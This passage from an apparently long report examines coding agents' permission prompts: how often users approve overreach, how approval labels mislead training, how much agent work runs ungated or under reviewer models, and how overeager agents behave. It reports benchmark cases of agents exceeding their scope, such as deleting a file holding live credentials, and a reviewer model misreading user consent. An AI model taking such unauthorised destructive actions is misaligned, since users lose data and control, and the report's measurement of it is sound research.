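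The standing rules gave the weakest protection. The group using them blocked 39.6% of overreach actions, compared with 59.6% for the group that decided on every action and 53.9% for the group whose requests the model filtered. After statistical adjustment, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-filtered group, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

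The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 they wrote. As a result, they still saw prompts for 199 overreach requests, and they approved 133. Another 15 overreach actions ran automatically under "allow" rules. In the other two groups, participants saw a prompt for every overreach action, and they approved all 238 that ran. Across the whole study, people approved 371 of the 386 overreach actions that ran, or 96%.

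Long-term fatigue can't explain this, because the whole study took about 11 minutes and nobody saw more than 18 prompts. Each prompt also described the action in plain language, with the amount or recipient. Participants probably welcomed some of the extra help. They approved 98 of the 109 requests to call the airport and confirm the flight. Other approvals conflicted with answers the same people had given before the task to questions about similar actions. Participants in the rules group approved 24 of the 56 overreach prompts for which they had earlier answered "never". Yan could not tell whether they had reconsidered or had just clicked.

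An approval of this kind changes the scope of the task. A user who says yes to the $25 lounge pass authorises the agent to buy it, but the approval doesn't show that the original request covered a lounge pass or that the agent could have bought one without asking. A developer who labels the purchase "in scope" and drops the prompt from the training example teaches the model that the original request was enough to authorise the purchase.

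Even a model built to judge permission can misjudge what an earlier approval covers. When Anthropic examined the overeager actions that its reviewer model had wrongly allowed, it found that the model usually recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. In some cases, the model treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as permission for the new one, which Anthropic considered a mistake because one approval doesn't establish a pattern.

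### How many of the labels are wrong

A calculation shows how far such approvals distort a set of labels. Let *p* be the share of prompted actions that are out of scope, meaning the user had not authorised them when the agent asked. Let *c* be the chance that the user denies an out-of-scope action, and *f* the chance that the user denies an in-scope one. The overall denial rate is then *pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

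If users deny a fraction *c* of out-of-scope actions, they approve (1 − *c*)/*c* such actions for each one they deny. If *c* is 0.136, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command, users approve about 6.4 for each denial.

Suppose *p* is 0.5% and users deny 3% of all prompts, as they do in Claude Code. A million prompts would include 5,000 out-of-scope requests, of which users would deny 680 and approve 4,320. They would deny 30,000 prompts in total, so only about 2.3% of denials would be of out-of-scope requests.

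The table varies both assumptions while keeping the overall denial rate at 3%. The figures are illustrative because *p* is a guess. The values of *c* come from Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts (0.05), all of Anthropic's testers (0.136), and Yan's participants who decided on every action (0.60).

| | *c* = 0.05 | *c* = 0.136 | *c* = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of denials that are out of scope, *p* = 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2% |
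| Share of denials that are out of scope, *p* = 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.3% | 10% |
| Share of denials that are out of scope, *p* = 2% | 3.3% | 9.1% | 40% |
| Out-of-scope actions approved for each one denied | 19 | 6.4 | 0.7 |

In all of these cases, denials are usually wrong as scope labels. Approvals are almost always right, but they add little information. In the example with a million prompts, 0.45% of approved actions are out of scope, compared with 0.5% of all requested actions. A developer who labelled every request "in scope" without looking at the answers would be right nearly as often.

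In this notation, a denial multiplies the odds that an action is out of scope by *c*/*f*, which was about ten in Yan's study. An approval multiplies those odds by (1 − *c*)/(1 − *f*). If the multiplier is near 1, the answer gives almost no information about scope.

Those multipliers depend partly on what the prompt shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging or misusing files, and in 31 of them the user had approved a prompt that didn't reveal what the command would do. A prompt for `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested prompts that gave more information. Participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55.0%) with a conventional prompt and 29 of 120 (24.2%) when the prompt set out the consequences.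 A plain chronological log reduced the number to 39, so most of the improvement came from the added information itself. Approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%.

| Setting | *c* | *f* | A denial multiplies the odds by | An approval multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, early in a session | 0.17 | 0.03 (assumed) | 5.7 | 0.86 |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | 0.05 | 0.03 (assumed) | 1.7 | 0.98 |
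| Yan's participants, deciding on every action | 0.60 | 0.06 | 10 | 0.43 |
| Unsafe requests, conventional prompt | 0.45 | 0.08 | 5.4 | 0.60 |
| Unsafe requests, prompt with consequences | 0.76 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 0.28 |

The studies used different people and different kinds of bad request, and *f* for Anthropic's testers is taken from Claude Code's overall denial rate, so only large differences between rows mean much. The last two rows are easier to compare because they come from a single experiment. The better prompt made people deny more requests, both safe and unsafe, so a denial was no stronger as evidence than before, but an approval was much stronger because people approved fewer unsafe requests.

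### Correcting the labels

Machine-learning researchers call errors of this kind label noise. *Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, shows that a developer who knows the error rates for two classes can correct for them if the rates add up to less than 1 and every example in a class has the same chance of being mislabeled. In permission records, users wrongly approve out-of-scope actions at rate 1 − *c* and wrongly deny in-scope actions at rate *f*. These rates add up to less than 1 whenever *c* is greater than *f*. Users can therefore approve most overreach and still leave usable data, provided they deny overreach at a higher rate than legitimate work.

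The simplest correction solves the formula for the denial rate, *d*, to find *p*:

*p* = (*d* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

Suppose that users deny 8.3% of requests to delete branches on a server, that *c* is 0.136 and that *f* is 0.03. The formula gives 0.053/0.106, so about half of these requests are out of scope, even though users approve nearly 92% of them.

To train a model, Natarajan and colleagues apply the same idea to the loss, the penalty that training assigns to a prediction. Let *L*ₒ be the penalty if the action really is out of scope and *L*ᵢ the penalty if it is in scope. The corrected penalties are:

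- for a denial, [(1 − *f*)*L*ₒ − (1 − *c*)*L*ᵢ] / (*c* − *f*)
- for an approval, [*cL*ᵢ − *fL*ₒ] / (*c* − *f*)

An out-of-scope action gets the first penalty with probability *c* and the second with probability 1 − *c*. On average, the terms in *L*ᵢ cancel, leaving exactly *L*ₒ, the penalty a correct label would have given. For an in-scope action, the terms in *L*ₒ cancel, leaving *L*ᵢ.

The correction divides by *c* − *f*, so it magnifies chance fluctuations in the data when that difference is small. The part of Natarajan and colleagues' error bound that depends on the model's flexibility grows in proportion to 1/(*c* − *f*). That factor is about 1.9 at the rates in Yan's study, 9.4 when *c* is 0.136 and *f* is 0.03, and 50 when *c* falls to 0.05. Errors of this type usually shrink with the square root of the number of examples, so a developer would need nearly 30 times as much data to make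 up for the fall in *c* from 0.136 to 0.05.

The developer must also know *c* and *f*. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes this requirement as the practical bottleneck for most such methods. The developer could estimate *c* with planted prompts like Anthropic's, but only for the kind of command planted, since Yan's participants refused some kinds of overreach far more often than others.

If the error rate depends on the individual request, a developer has to estimate a function instead of two numbers. Cheng, Liu and colleagues note in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (2022) that the noisy labels alone cannot determine this function. Suppose users deny 5% of requests to push code to a server. Perhaps few of these requests are out of scope and users catch most of them, or many are out of scope but look harmless. The records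 would be the same in either case. Cheng and colleagues address this by assuming that similar examples have similar error rates. This assumption is risky for commands, since two pushes can differ by one word and have very different effects.

Estimates also go wrong when users make more errors as a session goes on. Users might deny one kind of request, which is always out of scope, 17% of the time early on and 5% of the time after many prompts. A developer who applied the average *c* of 0.136 throughout, with *f* at 0.03, would calculate that an impossible 132% of the early requests were out of scope, and only 19% of the late ones. A model trained without any correction could learn that the same action becomes more acceptable during a session, even though only the user's attention has changed.

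Nagaraj, Gerych and colleagues developed methods for training on labels whose error rates change over time in *Learning from Time Series under Temporal Label Noise* (2024). They proved that if a developer knows the error rates at each step, a model trained on the noisy labels can still learn what it would have learned from clean ones. In their experiments, methods that assumed a constant error rate did worse. Their methods can also estimate the changing rates from the data, but only by assuming that the correct label is always the most likely one to be recorded. Permission prompts violate this assumption badly, because the correct response to a dangerous command is to refuse it, and about 83% of Anthropic's testers approved one even early in a session. A developer would probably have to measure the decline in refusals of dangerous commands directly, by planting test prompts at different points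 in many sessions. The rate at which users refuse legitimate requests may also change, and would have to be measured separately.

### Approvals that deserve more weight

These calculations give all approvals equal weight, but some approvals involve much more thought than others. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) shows that label noise that varies between examples becomes manageable if each label has a confidence score. Traces contain no such score, but a developer might be able to build one from clues in them.

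The time a user takes to answer a prompt may indicate how strongly they prefer the option they chose. Psychologists often describe a choice with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold. The evidence accumulates faster when the options differ more in value, so a quick choice suggests a strong preference. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times to infer the strength of preferences, and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) estimates people's preferences from their choices and response times together. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) applies the approach to groups of people who want different things.

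The model applies only when the person is weighing the options. At a permission prompt, an instant yes may mean that the command was obviously fine or that the user never read it. A slower yes is more useful because it is less likely to be a reflex and suggests a close case, where a developer most needs examples. A very long delay, however, may reflect waiting rather than thought. The reviewers whom Yu and colleagues followed took a median of 3.9 hours to respond in the earlier half of their reviews and 13.5 hours in the later half, while leaving fewer comments, probably because the requests spent longer in a queue. A developer would therefore want to discount approvals that came too fast for the user to have read the command, and ignore the extra time when the user had walked away.

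An approval is stronger evidence of what a user will allow if the user edited the command first. A programmer who changes `git push origin --delete release-1.4` to `git branch -d release-1.4` before approving has read the command and limited the deletion to their own machine.

The first approval of a kind of action should also count for more than the twentieth. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of research on computer warnings, describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 seconds within three exposures. But people may still overlook a new kind of command if the prompt looks the same as always. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, although it stood out from the routine ones around it. Another review, *The Role of User Behaviour in Improving Cyber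 Security Management*, reports that people keep paying attention to warnings whose appearance changes. A harness might therefore collect better labels for unusual requests if it made their prompts look different.

Finally, a developer can check whether the user kept the work that followed. Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of the code agents wrote survived into users' commits. An approved edit is a stronger example if the user later commits it and a weaker one if the user deletes it. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, the figure was 65.0%, but they caution that those users may have checked less. Survival also applies only to work that ends up in the code. If the programmer approved the deletion of `release-1.4` by reflex and then committed a good bug fix, the commit would count in favour of the whole session, including the deletion.

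## Do sessions without prompts make up most of what models learn from?

These corrections apply only to calls that a user was asked about. If agents do most of their work without asking, even well-corrected labels cover a small part of the record. The rest consists of actions that users had no chance to refuse. The size of that remainder depends on whether one counts sessions, tool calls or the examples that developers end up training on.

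### One session in four

In its February study of agent autonomy, Anthropic measured how often people let Claude Code run without any manual approval, using data on people who had signed up after September 19, 2025. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Anthropic interprets this gradual rise as a sign of growing trust, but adds that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the rise may come from users adjusting the settings to their preferences. The rise may also reflect who stays, since people who turn the prompts off early may be more likely to reach 750 sessions than people who keep answering them.

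Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is everything the agent does in response to one message.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. That may be right, but the published curves combine all of each group's sessions, so they don't show whether the extra interruptions came in auto-approved sessions.

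Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions in June 2026 started in `bypassPermissions` mode. This later figure covers users at every level of experience. Few of these users can have turned off the prompts by accident, because a project's own settings files cannot start a session in this mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Downloading somebody else's project therefore does not switch the checks off. The figure does not account for users who switch into or out of the mode partway through a session. Measured by number of sessions, work without prompts was a clear minority in June.

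Allow rules make it harder to count sessions without prompts. In the same month, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and Anthropic reports that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had a rule such as `Bash(python:*)`, which lets the agent run any Python program. These are presumably shares of all active users, since they add up to nearly 49.5%. Anthropic considers the Python rules practically equivalent to allowing everything, because a Python program can do whatever a shell command can.

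That is a fair judgement about security, but the two kinds of rule affect the record differently. If the agent requests `git push origin --delete release-1.4` directly, the command doesn't match a Python rule, so the programmer still sees a prompt, which only a blanket rule would remove. If people with blanket rules account for 5% of the sessions that don't start in bypass mode, counting their sessions as ungated raises the ungated total from 25% to about 29%.

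Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have either used `bypassPermissions` or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This counts everyone who has done either even once, so it is weak evidence of how much work runs without prompts.

Other products offer similar choices. GitHub lets Copilot users in the VS Code editor pick a permission level for each session: Default, Bypass Approvals or Autopilot (GitHub, 2026). In Autopilot, agents approve their own actions and keep working until the task is complete. Cursor, the maker of a code editor with built-in agents, publishes statistics on how many tokens (the units of text that models process) people use and how many agents they run at once. It doesn't break these down by run mode. Claude Code's figures may not carry over to either product.

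Survey evidence suggests that people use agents more cautiously at work. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), based on a survey from May, describes workplace agent use as still mostly monitored. But the share of respondents who strongly agreed that security concerns were a barrier to using agents fell from 56% to 44% in a year. A developer can also monitor an agent by reading its output afterwards, so a large share of sessions could run without permission prompts even if most work is monitored.

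### From sessions to tool calls

Because imitation trains a model on each of the agent's actions, a session with 300 tool calls counts for more than one with 30. Let *s* be the share of sessions that are ungated, and let *k* be the average number of tool calls in an ungated session divided by the average number in the others. If the other sessions average *c* calls each, then *N* sessions contain *sNkc* ungated calls and (1 − *s*)*Nc* others. The ungated share of all tool calls is therefore

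*sk* / (*sk* + 1 − *s*)

| Share of sessions that are ungated | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 43% | 56% |
| 25% | 25% | 40% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 40% | 40% | 57% | 67% | 77% |

Ungated calls are the majority when *k* exceeds (1 − *s*)/*s*. At the June figure of 25%, ungated sessions would have to be more than three times as long as the others. For the most experienced users in the February study, who auto-approved over 40% of sessions, being 1.5 times as long would be enough.

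*k* is probably above 1. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that users couldn't start a large task and walk away under the old default, because Claude Code asked before every file write and shell command. People with large tasks therefore had a reason to turn the prompts off. The formula is the same whether ungated sessions are longer because nothing interrupts them or because people choose that mode for longer jobs.

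How far *k* exceeds 1 is harder to establish. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took about ten actions per user message on average. It took about eight per turn when the user made more than 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the work, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the decisions about what to do. If ungated sessions averaged 16 actions per turn and all others averaged eight, with equal numbers of turns, *k* would be 2 and ungated calls would make up 40% of the total.

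But the study grouped sessions by who made the decisions, and a user can let the agent plan while still answering every prompt. Session length also varies between groups of users. Four turns of ten actions make about 40 actions per session, whereas the sessions Baumann and colleagues collected from open-source developers average about 111 tool calls. Their collection pools all permission modes, so we can't calculate *k* from it either.

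Typical sessions are a poor guide to *k* because it compares averages, which a few very long sessions can dominate. In the February study, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest one in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes by early January. If people turn off the prompts mainly for those very long runs, *k* could be well above 3 even though most ungated sessions look ordinary. These figures don't determine *k*, but anyone with the logs could compute it by counting tool calls separately for each permission mode.

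According to Cursor, the most active 10% of its users accounted for nearly two-thirds of all tokens over four weeks. Of those users, 86.6% had started a chat while another agent was still running, compared with 25.2% of users between the 50th and 90th percentiles. People running several agents at once have little time to answer prompts from each.

If these heavy users left 40% of their work ungated and everyone else left 20% (Anthropic's figures for experienced and new users), about 33% of all work would be ungated. For ungated work to make up a majority, ungated sessions would also have to be longer than the same person's other sessions.

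Wu and colleagues found that the autonomy developers reported giving their agents varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. If permission modes follow the same pattern, sessions without prompts come disproportionately from certain developers, and a model trained on those sessions learns mostly how those developers work. Developers who reported giving more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often, so their answers to the few prompts they still see are probably weak labels.

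### Calls that no user judged

Even in Manual mode, calls that only read files inside the project don't trigger a prompt. Baumann and colleagues sorted almost two million tool calls by type and found that 14.7% were file reads, 7.7% were text searches and 0.7% were searches for file names, or about 23% in total. Another 12.3% were file commands, which include harmless ones such as `ls`, which lists a folder, but also `rm`, which deletes files.

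Let *h* be the share of calls in the remaining sessions that reach the user. Users then judge (1 − *s*)*h* / (*sk* + 1 − *s*) of all calls. With this mix of calls and no allow rules, *h* could be at most about 0.77. At *s* = 0.25, users would judge at most 58% of all calls if ungated sessions were the same length as the others (*k* = 1), and 38% if they were three times as long (*k* = 3). If allow rules and harmless shell commands removed the prompt from another tenth of calls in the remaining sessions, the 58% would fall to 50%.

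So calls that no user judged probably already made up the majority in June. This is less of a concern because some calls, such as listing the files in a project, don't need a prompt. For learning about scope, only actions that change something or expose private data matter, and their number again depends on the unknown *k*.

All of these estimates cover interactive use. Anthropic's study left out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. In non-interactive use, another program starts the session, for example to review each proposed code change overnight. Usually nobody is there to answer a prompt, so including these sessions would lower the share of calls that users judge. A reviewer model or `dontAsk` mode can still refuse calls in them, though.

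For the February study, Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to run their own agents. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of the calls. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones.

People appear to be involved in most agent work, but Anthropic treats these numbers as an upper bound because its manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Being in the loop is also a much looser standard than answering a prompt about the call. The sample supports the narrower conclusion that at least about a quarter of these calls had no human involved.

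### When a reviewer model becomes the default

The June figures describe Claude Code before its default changed. On August 14, Claude Code began starting new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans in auto mode, where a reviewer model checks the agent's actions. Anthropic initially left the mode optional for enterprise customers. In October, it said auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* reports that from version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code start in auto mode on every plan. Users who have set `bypassPermissions` as their default keep it.

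The change therefore mostly replaces sessions in which a user would have answered prompts, and many ungated sessions may continue as before. Suppose a quarter of sessions remain ungated, half move to a reviewer model and a quarter keep the prompts, and that each ungated or reviewed session contains three times as many tool calls as a session with prompts. Ungated sessions would contain 30% of all calls, reviewed sessions 60% and sessions with prompts 10%. Counting reviewed sessions as ungated would put the ungated share of calls at 90%, three times the correct figure.

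Ungated and reviewed sessions leave different evidence. Nothing checks the deletion of `release-1.4` before it happens in an ungated session, while in a reviewed session a model has at least compared the command with the request, and it sometimes refuses. At Gusto, a payroll company that adopted auto mode, the reviewer model refused at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May, according to Anthropic.

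Auto mode also suspends allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as those for Python, so some calls that used to run unchecked are now checked. Making auto mode the default can therefore increase the number of checked calls while people judge fewer.

Cursor has similarly made Auto-review the default. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), which tracks the company's documentation, recorded the change in June. The alternatives are Allowlist, which relies on stored rules, and Run Everything. Cursor describes the rules and the reviewer as best-effort guardrails, not hard security boundaries.

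Users may also switch modes without much thought. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode* explains why one user's setting kept changing. The card that asks the user to approve a command has a pre-ticked checkbox that enables Auto-review. Clicking "Run" without unticking it approves the command and also changes the run mode from then on. When a trace shows a user switching modes this way, the switch reflects Cursor's default as much as the user's decision, so it doesn't show that the user considers everything the agent does afterwards to be in scope.

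### Whose sessions developers may use

Usage figures describe all sessions, but developers can train only on those they are allowed to use. GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* that from April 24, 2026 it would train models on interaction data from the individual Copilot plans (Free, Pro and Pro+) unless the user opted out. This data includes user inputs, Copilot's outputs, code snippets and "associated context". GitHub may use this data even when it comes from work in a private repository, but it does not train on the repository's stored contents. Users who had opted out of an earlier data-collection setting remain opted out.

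GitHub excludes Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise sessions from training. Some of the developers Salerno and colleagues surveyed were more careful at work, and companies can impose stricter settings on their staff. The sessions available for training may therefore be less supervised than sessions in general.

Suppose that 35% of sessions on individual accounts and 15% on business accounts are ungated, and that the two kinds of account produce equal numbers of sessions. The overall share would be 25%, as in Claude Code. With *k* at 3, ungated calls would make up half of all calls but about 62% of calls on individual accounts.

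Anthropic can use Claude Code sessions from accounts that opted in. But people who opt in may differ from those who don't in how private their work is and how closely they watch the agent.

Some sessions are available to everyone. Baumann and colleagues collected sessions from public code repositories whose owners had chosen to log them and whose licences allow redistribution, so any laboratory can study or train on the collection, whatever the terms of its own products. But the collection is hardly representative. About 69% of the sessions come from Claude Code, about 16% come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool, and the developers are early adopters of that tool.

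GitHub's terms allow it to use interaction data for developing and improving models, but that is not evidence that it trains models on the data. It could instead look for common failures or build tests. Even if it does train a model, that could be a small one that predicts the next line of code. None of these uses would necessarily teach an agent anything about scope. GitHub's examples of interaction data are prompts, suggestions and code snippets. Answers to permission prompts might count as "associated context", but the announcement does not mention them. A company could also remove every permission decision from millions of sessions before training on them.

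### What filtering does to the mix

Developers rarely train on everything they collect. They may keep only successful sessions, remove duplicates or limit how much any one session contributes. To include this in the formula, let *r* be the chance that a call from an ungated session ends up in the training set, divided by the chance for a call from any other session. The ungated share of the training examples is then

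*skr* / (*skr* + 1 − *s*)

With *s* at 0.25 and *k* at 3, half of all calls are ungated. They make up 67% of the examples if the filter keeps them at twice the rate of gated calls, and 33% if it keeps them at half the rate of gated calls.

Selecting successful sessions may push *r* above 1. A user's refusal can leave a task unfinished, as it did with the old branch on the server, while an ungated agent continues. Gated and ungated sessions also have different users. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if a model judged that the person had achieved their goal and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. Sessions in which the user appeared to be a novice at the task met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher, so a filter that kept only verified successes would keep the latter about twice as often.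 Expert sessions also had about 12 actions per prompt, compared with five for novices.

In the extreme case where every ungated session looked like an expert's and every other session looked like a novice's, with equal numbers of turns, *k* would be 2.4 and *r* about 2. At *s* = 0.25, ungated calls would then make up about 62% of the examples. Both groups actually contain experts and novices, so expertise alone probably has a much smaller effect. The ungated share could still be higher if ungated sessions also have more turns or avoid failures caused by refusals.

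Other filters have the opposite effect. Ten thousand nearly identical file edits from one long run are less useful than ten thousand from different projects, so a developer might take an equal number of examples from each session. The length of ungated sessions would then no longer matter, and their share would fall back to 25%. A developer might also remove sessions with destructive commands, which would lower *r* if those commands are more common in ungated sessions.

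Filtering by results also removes some of the strongest objections. In the collection by Baumann and colleagues, session logs are published together with saved code, so a session may be missing if the user abandoned the agent's work entirely. If the programmer who refused the deletion lost patience and finished the cleanup by hand, the collection would have no record of the refusal. A developer who keeps only sessions with committed code would also exclude such sessions, and the remaining data would contain fewer refusals than the agent received.

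It remains unproven that work without permission prompts makes up most of what models learn from users' sessions. Under plausible assumptions, its share could be anywhere from a quarter to two-thirds.

### Training with nobody to ask

Much agent training does not use people's sessions at all. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks in simulated environments, and whether users turn off their prompts has no direct effect on what happens there. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of such training for one of the company's coding models. (Cursor has also trained on live users' interactions.)

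Composer 2 began as an open model, Kimi K2.5. After further training on code, it attempted a large set of programming tasks in environments that imitate real Cursor sessions. Each environment ran on its own virtual machine, an isolated simulated computer. The reward depended on whether the code was correct and concise and followed good engineering practice. Other rewards covered coding style and communication, and there were penalties for habits such as leaving items unfinished on a to-do list the model had created.

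Cursor used the same harness in training as in the product and ran a copy of the product's servers to support the tools. Permission prompts may therefore have appeared in training too, though Cursor does not mention them in its description of the environments. It does say that tools sometimes behave differently in training, for example by checking their inputs more strictly.

People cannot approve commands at this scale. Each cluster of machines can start more than 500 environments per second and manage hundreds of thousands at once. The environments must either run commands without asking or have a program answer the prompts. In the first case, no permission prompts appear in any of the model's attempts, although the virtual machine and strict network controls still limit the damage.

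If one of these tasks asked the model to clean up old branches, the model could also delete `release-1.4` without anyone refusing. It would receive a lower reward only if the task's designers had written a check that the branch was kept.

Published datasets for training agents have a similar gap. Baumann and colleagues compared their collection with ten earlier ones. Eight of the ten contain agents' tool calls, but none contains prompts written by people. Some of them, such as CoderForge-Preview and Agent Data Protocol, were made specifically to train agents. A dataset without messages from users is very unlikely to contain their answers to permission prompts.

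An environment can include a simulated user. Two benchmarks, SWE-Together and SWE-INTERACT, use material from that collection to build simulated users who respond to the agent over several turns. A simulated user could also refuse a tool call, as long as the designers specified what the user wanted to protect.

Training without prompts can still teach some limits. Cursor tests whether its model avoids editing code when the user has only asked a question, and how the model responds when a user interrupts with feedback. It also adds rewards when it notices unwanted behaviour during training. These tests and rewards can encode a limit more reliably than a user's hurried click on a permission prompt, but they cover only the limits a developer thought to include.

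One company's report doesn't show how every laboratory trains its agents. But if most of a model's practice comes from environments like these, most of the actions it learns from happen without a permission prompt, even if every user leaves the prompts on. Persuading more users to answer prompts would then change little unless developers also included those answers in the simulated tasks.

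## How much overreach do unprompted sessions contain, and what marks it?

A session without prompts can succeed even if the agent overreached, as in the branch cleanup with all checks off. A filter that keeps successful sessions would then include the unwanted deletion in the next model's training data as a good example.

Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate each session's success from 0 to 100, and they suggest that such ratings could help train reward models, which score another model's output during reinforcement learning. The ratings are based on whether the agent did what the user asked, how the session ended, how efficiently the agent worked, whether the code looks correct, and how the user seemed to feel about it. The ending counts heavily, and a commit counts strongly in the session's favour. The criteria don't include whether the agent stayed within scope, so an unwanted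 deletion lowers the rating only if the user complains or something visibly breaks. 87.5% of sessions scored 50 or more. They advise validating the ratings further before anyone builds on them.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured task success and unnecessary changes separately, using about 7,400 small tasks built from real software projects. On the tasks that involved writing code, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed the objective in 1.0% of runs and changed its environment more than the task required in 9.8%, for example by installing packages. At least 8.8% of runs therefore met the objective but also made an unnecessary change, and a filter that checks only the objective would keep them. A language model judged both measures, though, and many users wouldn't mind an extra package.

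### Overreach with the permission gate off

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, built a benchmark for more serious cases. Let *A* be the set of actions that a request authorises, explicitly or implicitly. For an action *op*, let *W* be everything it changes (files, running programs, network connections or Git data) and *S* everything it reads from a fixed list of sensitive places, such as a folder of access keys. The action is overeager if

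*op* ∉ *A* and (*W* ≠ ∅ or *S* ≠ ∅).

This is close to overreach as defined here, but it leaves out harmless reading and anything the agent only talks about doing.

In one scenario, a user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A cautious agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five and still passed the test for completing the task, which checked only that a junk file was gone. Three of the four products in the study destroyed the credentials.

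The benchmark has 500 such scenarios. Each contains at least one trap, an out-of-scope action that a program can detect afterwards. Qu and colleagues ran the four products with six models, for about 7,500 runs. They switched off the permission gate, so the runs resemble ungated sessions. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent fell into at least one trap, for the three models they tried in every product.

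| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

The first three harnesses let the agent continue by default, and their overreach rates range from 5.4% to 27.7%. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, stayed between 0.2% and 4.5% and completed slightly more tasks than the others. Qu and colleagues excluded OpenHands runs that ran out of time, but this can't explain the gap. With GLM-4.6, the agent overreached in 22 of 488 completed runs. If it had also overreached in all 12 excluded runs, the rate would be 6.8%, still about half of Claude Code's.

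It is less clear that asking made the difference, because changing the harness also changes the agent's instructions and tools, and the study did not vary these one at a time. OpenHands was also not safer on every type of task. In a repeat of the benchmark with fewer combinations, it overreached in 20.0% of runs on cleanup tasks, compared with 8.0% for Claude Code and 9.3% for Codex, though there were only 25 cleanup scenarios.

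The rates are also a poor measure of severity. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate in the study but fell into only 14 traps of the most serious kind, compared with 39 for Claude Code with GLM-4.6.

Two people rechecked a sample of 50 runs. They agreed with the program on 19 of the 25 runs it had marked as overeager and found none that it had missed. They could see the program's verdicts, so their check was not independent. If about a quarter of all the marked runs were marked wrongly, the benchmark's average rate would fall from 10.8% to roughly 8%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often agents overreach in ordinary work, because every scenario contains a trap and most real tasks probably don't.

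### When the user spells out the limits

Qu and colleagues also tested whether stating the scope reduces overreach. They wrote 76 scenarios in two versions that differed only in whether the prompt included a section headed "Scope of consent". Claude Code running GLM-4.6 never overreached with that section and did so in 17.1% of scenarios (13 of 76) without it. Removing the section raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. Most requests people type to an agent, such as "clean up old branches", resemble the version without the section.

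The size of this effect is uncertain. When Qu and colleagues repeated the MiniMax runs without the consent section under a different random seed, the rate was 6.6% instead of 21.1%. In the full benchmark, which also varied the wording, the files and the distractions, GLM-4.6 overreached in 14.4% of scenarios that gave no hint about the limits. The rate was only 2.6 percentage points lower when scenarios explicitly stated what was out of scope, and that difference could be due to chance.

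A stated limit also lets anyone who reads the trace later label a violation with some confidence, even if nobody objected at the time, because they can compare the agent's actions with the user's words. If the user asked only to "clean up old branches", a later reader has to guess whether that covered `release-1.4`, just as the agent did.

### Reading more than the request needs

An agent can overreach without changing anything, by reading data the task doesn't require. In *OVERACT*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that look up private data through services such as banking, healthcare and travel booking. A user who asks for an account balance needs one lookup, but the agent may also fetch the transaction history and card details.

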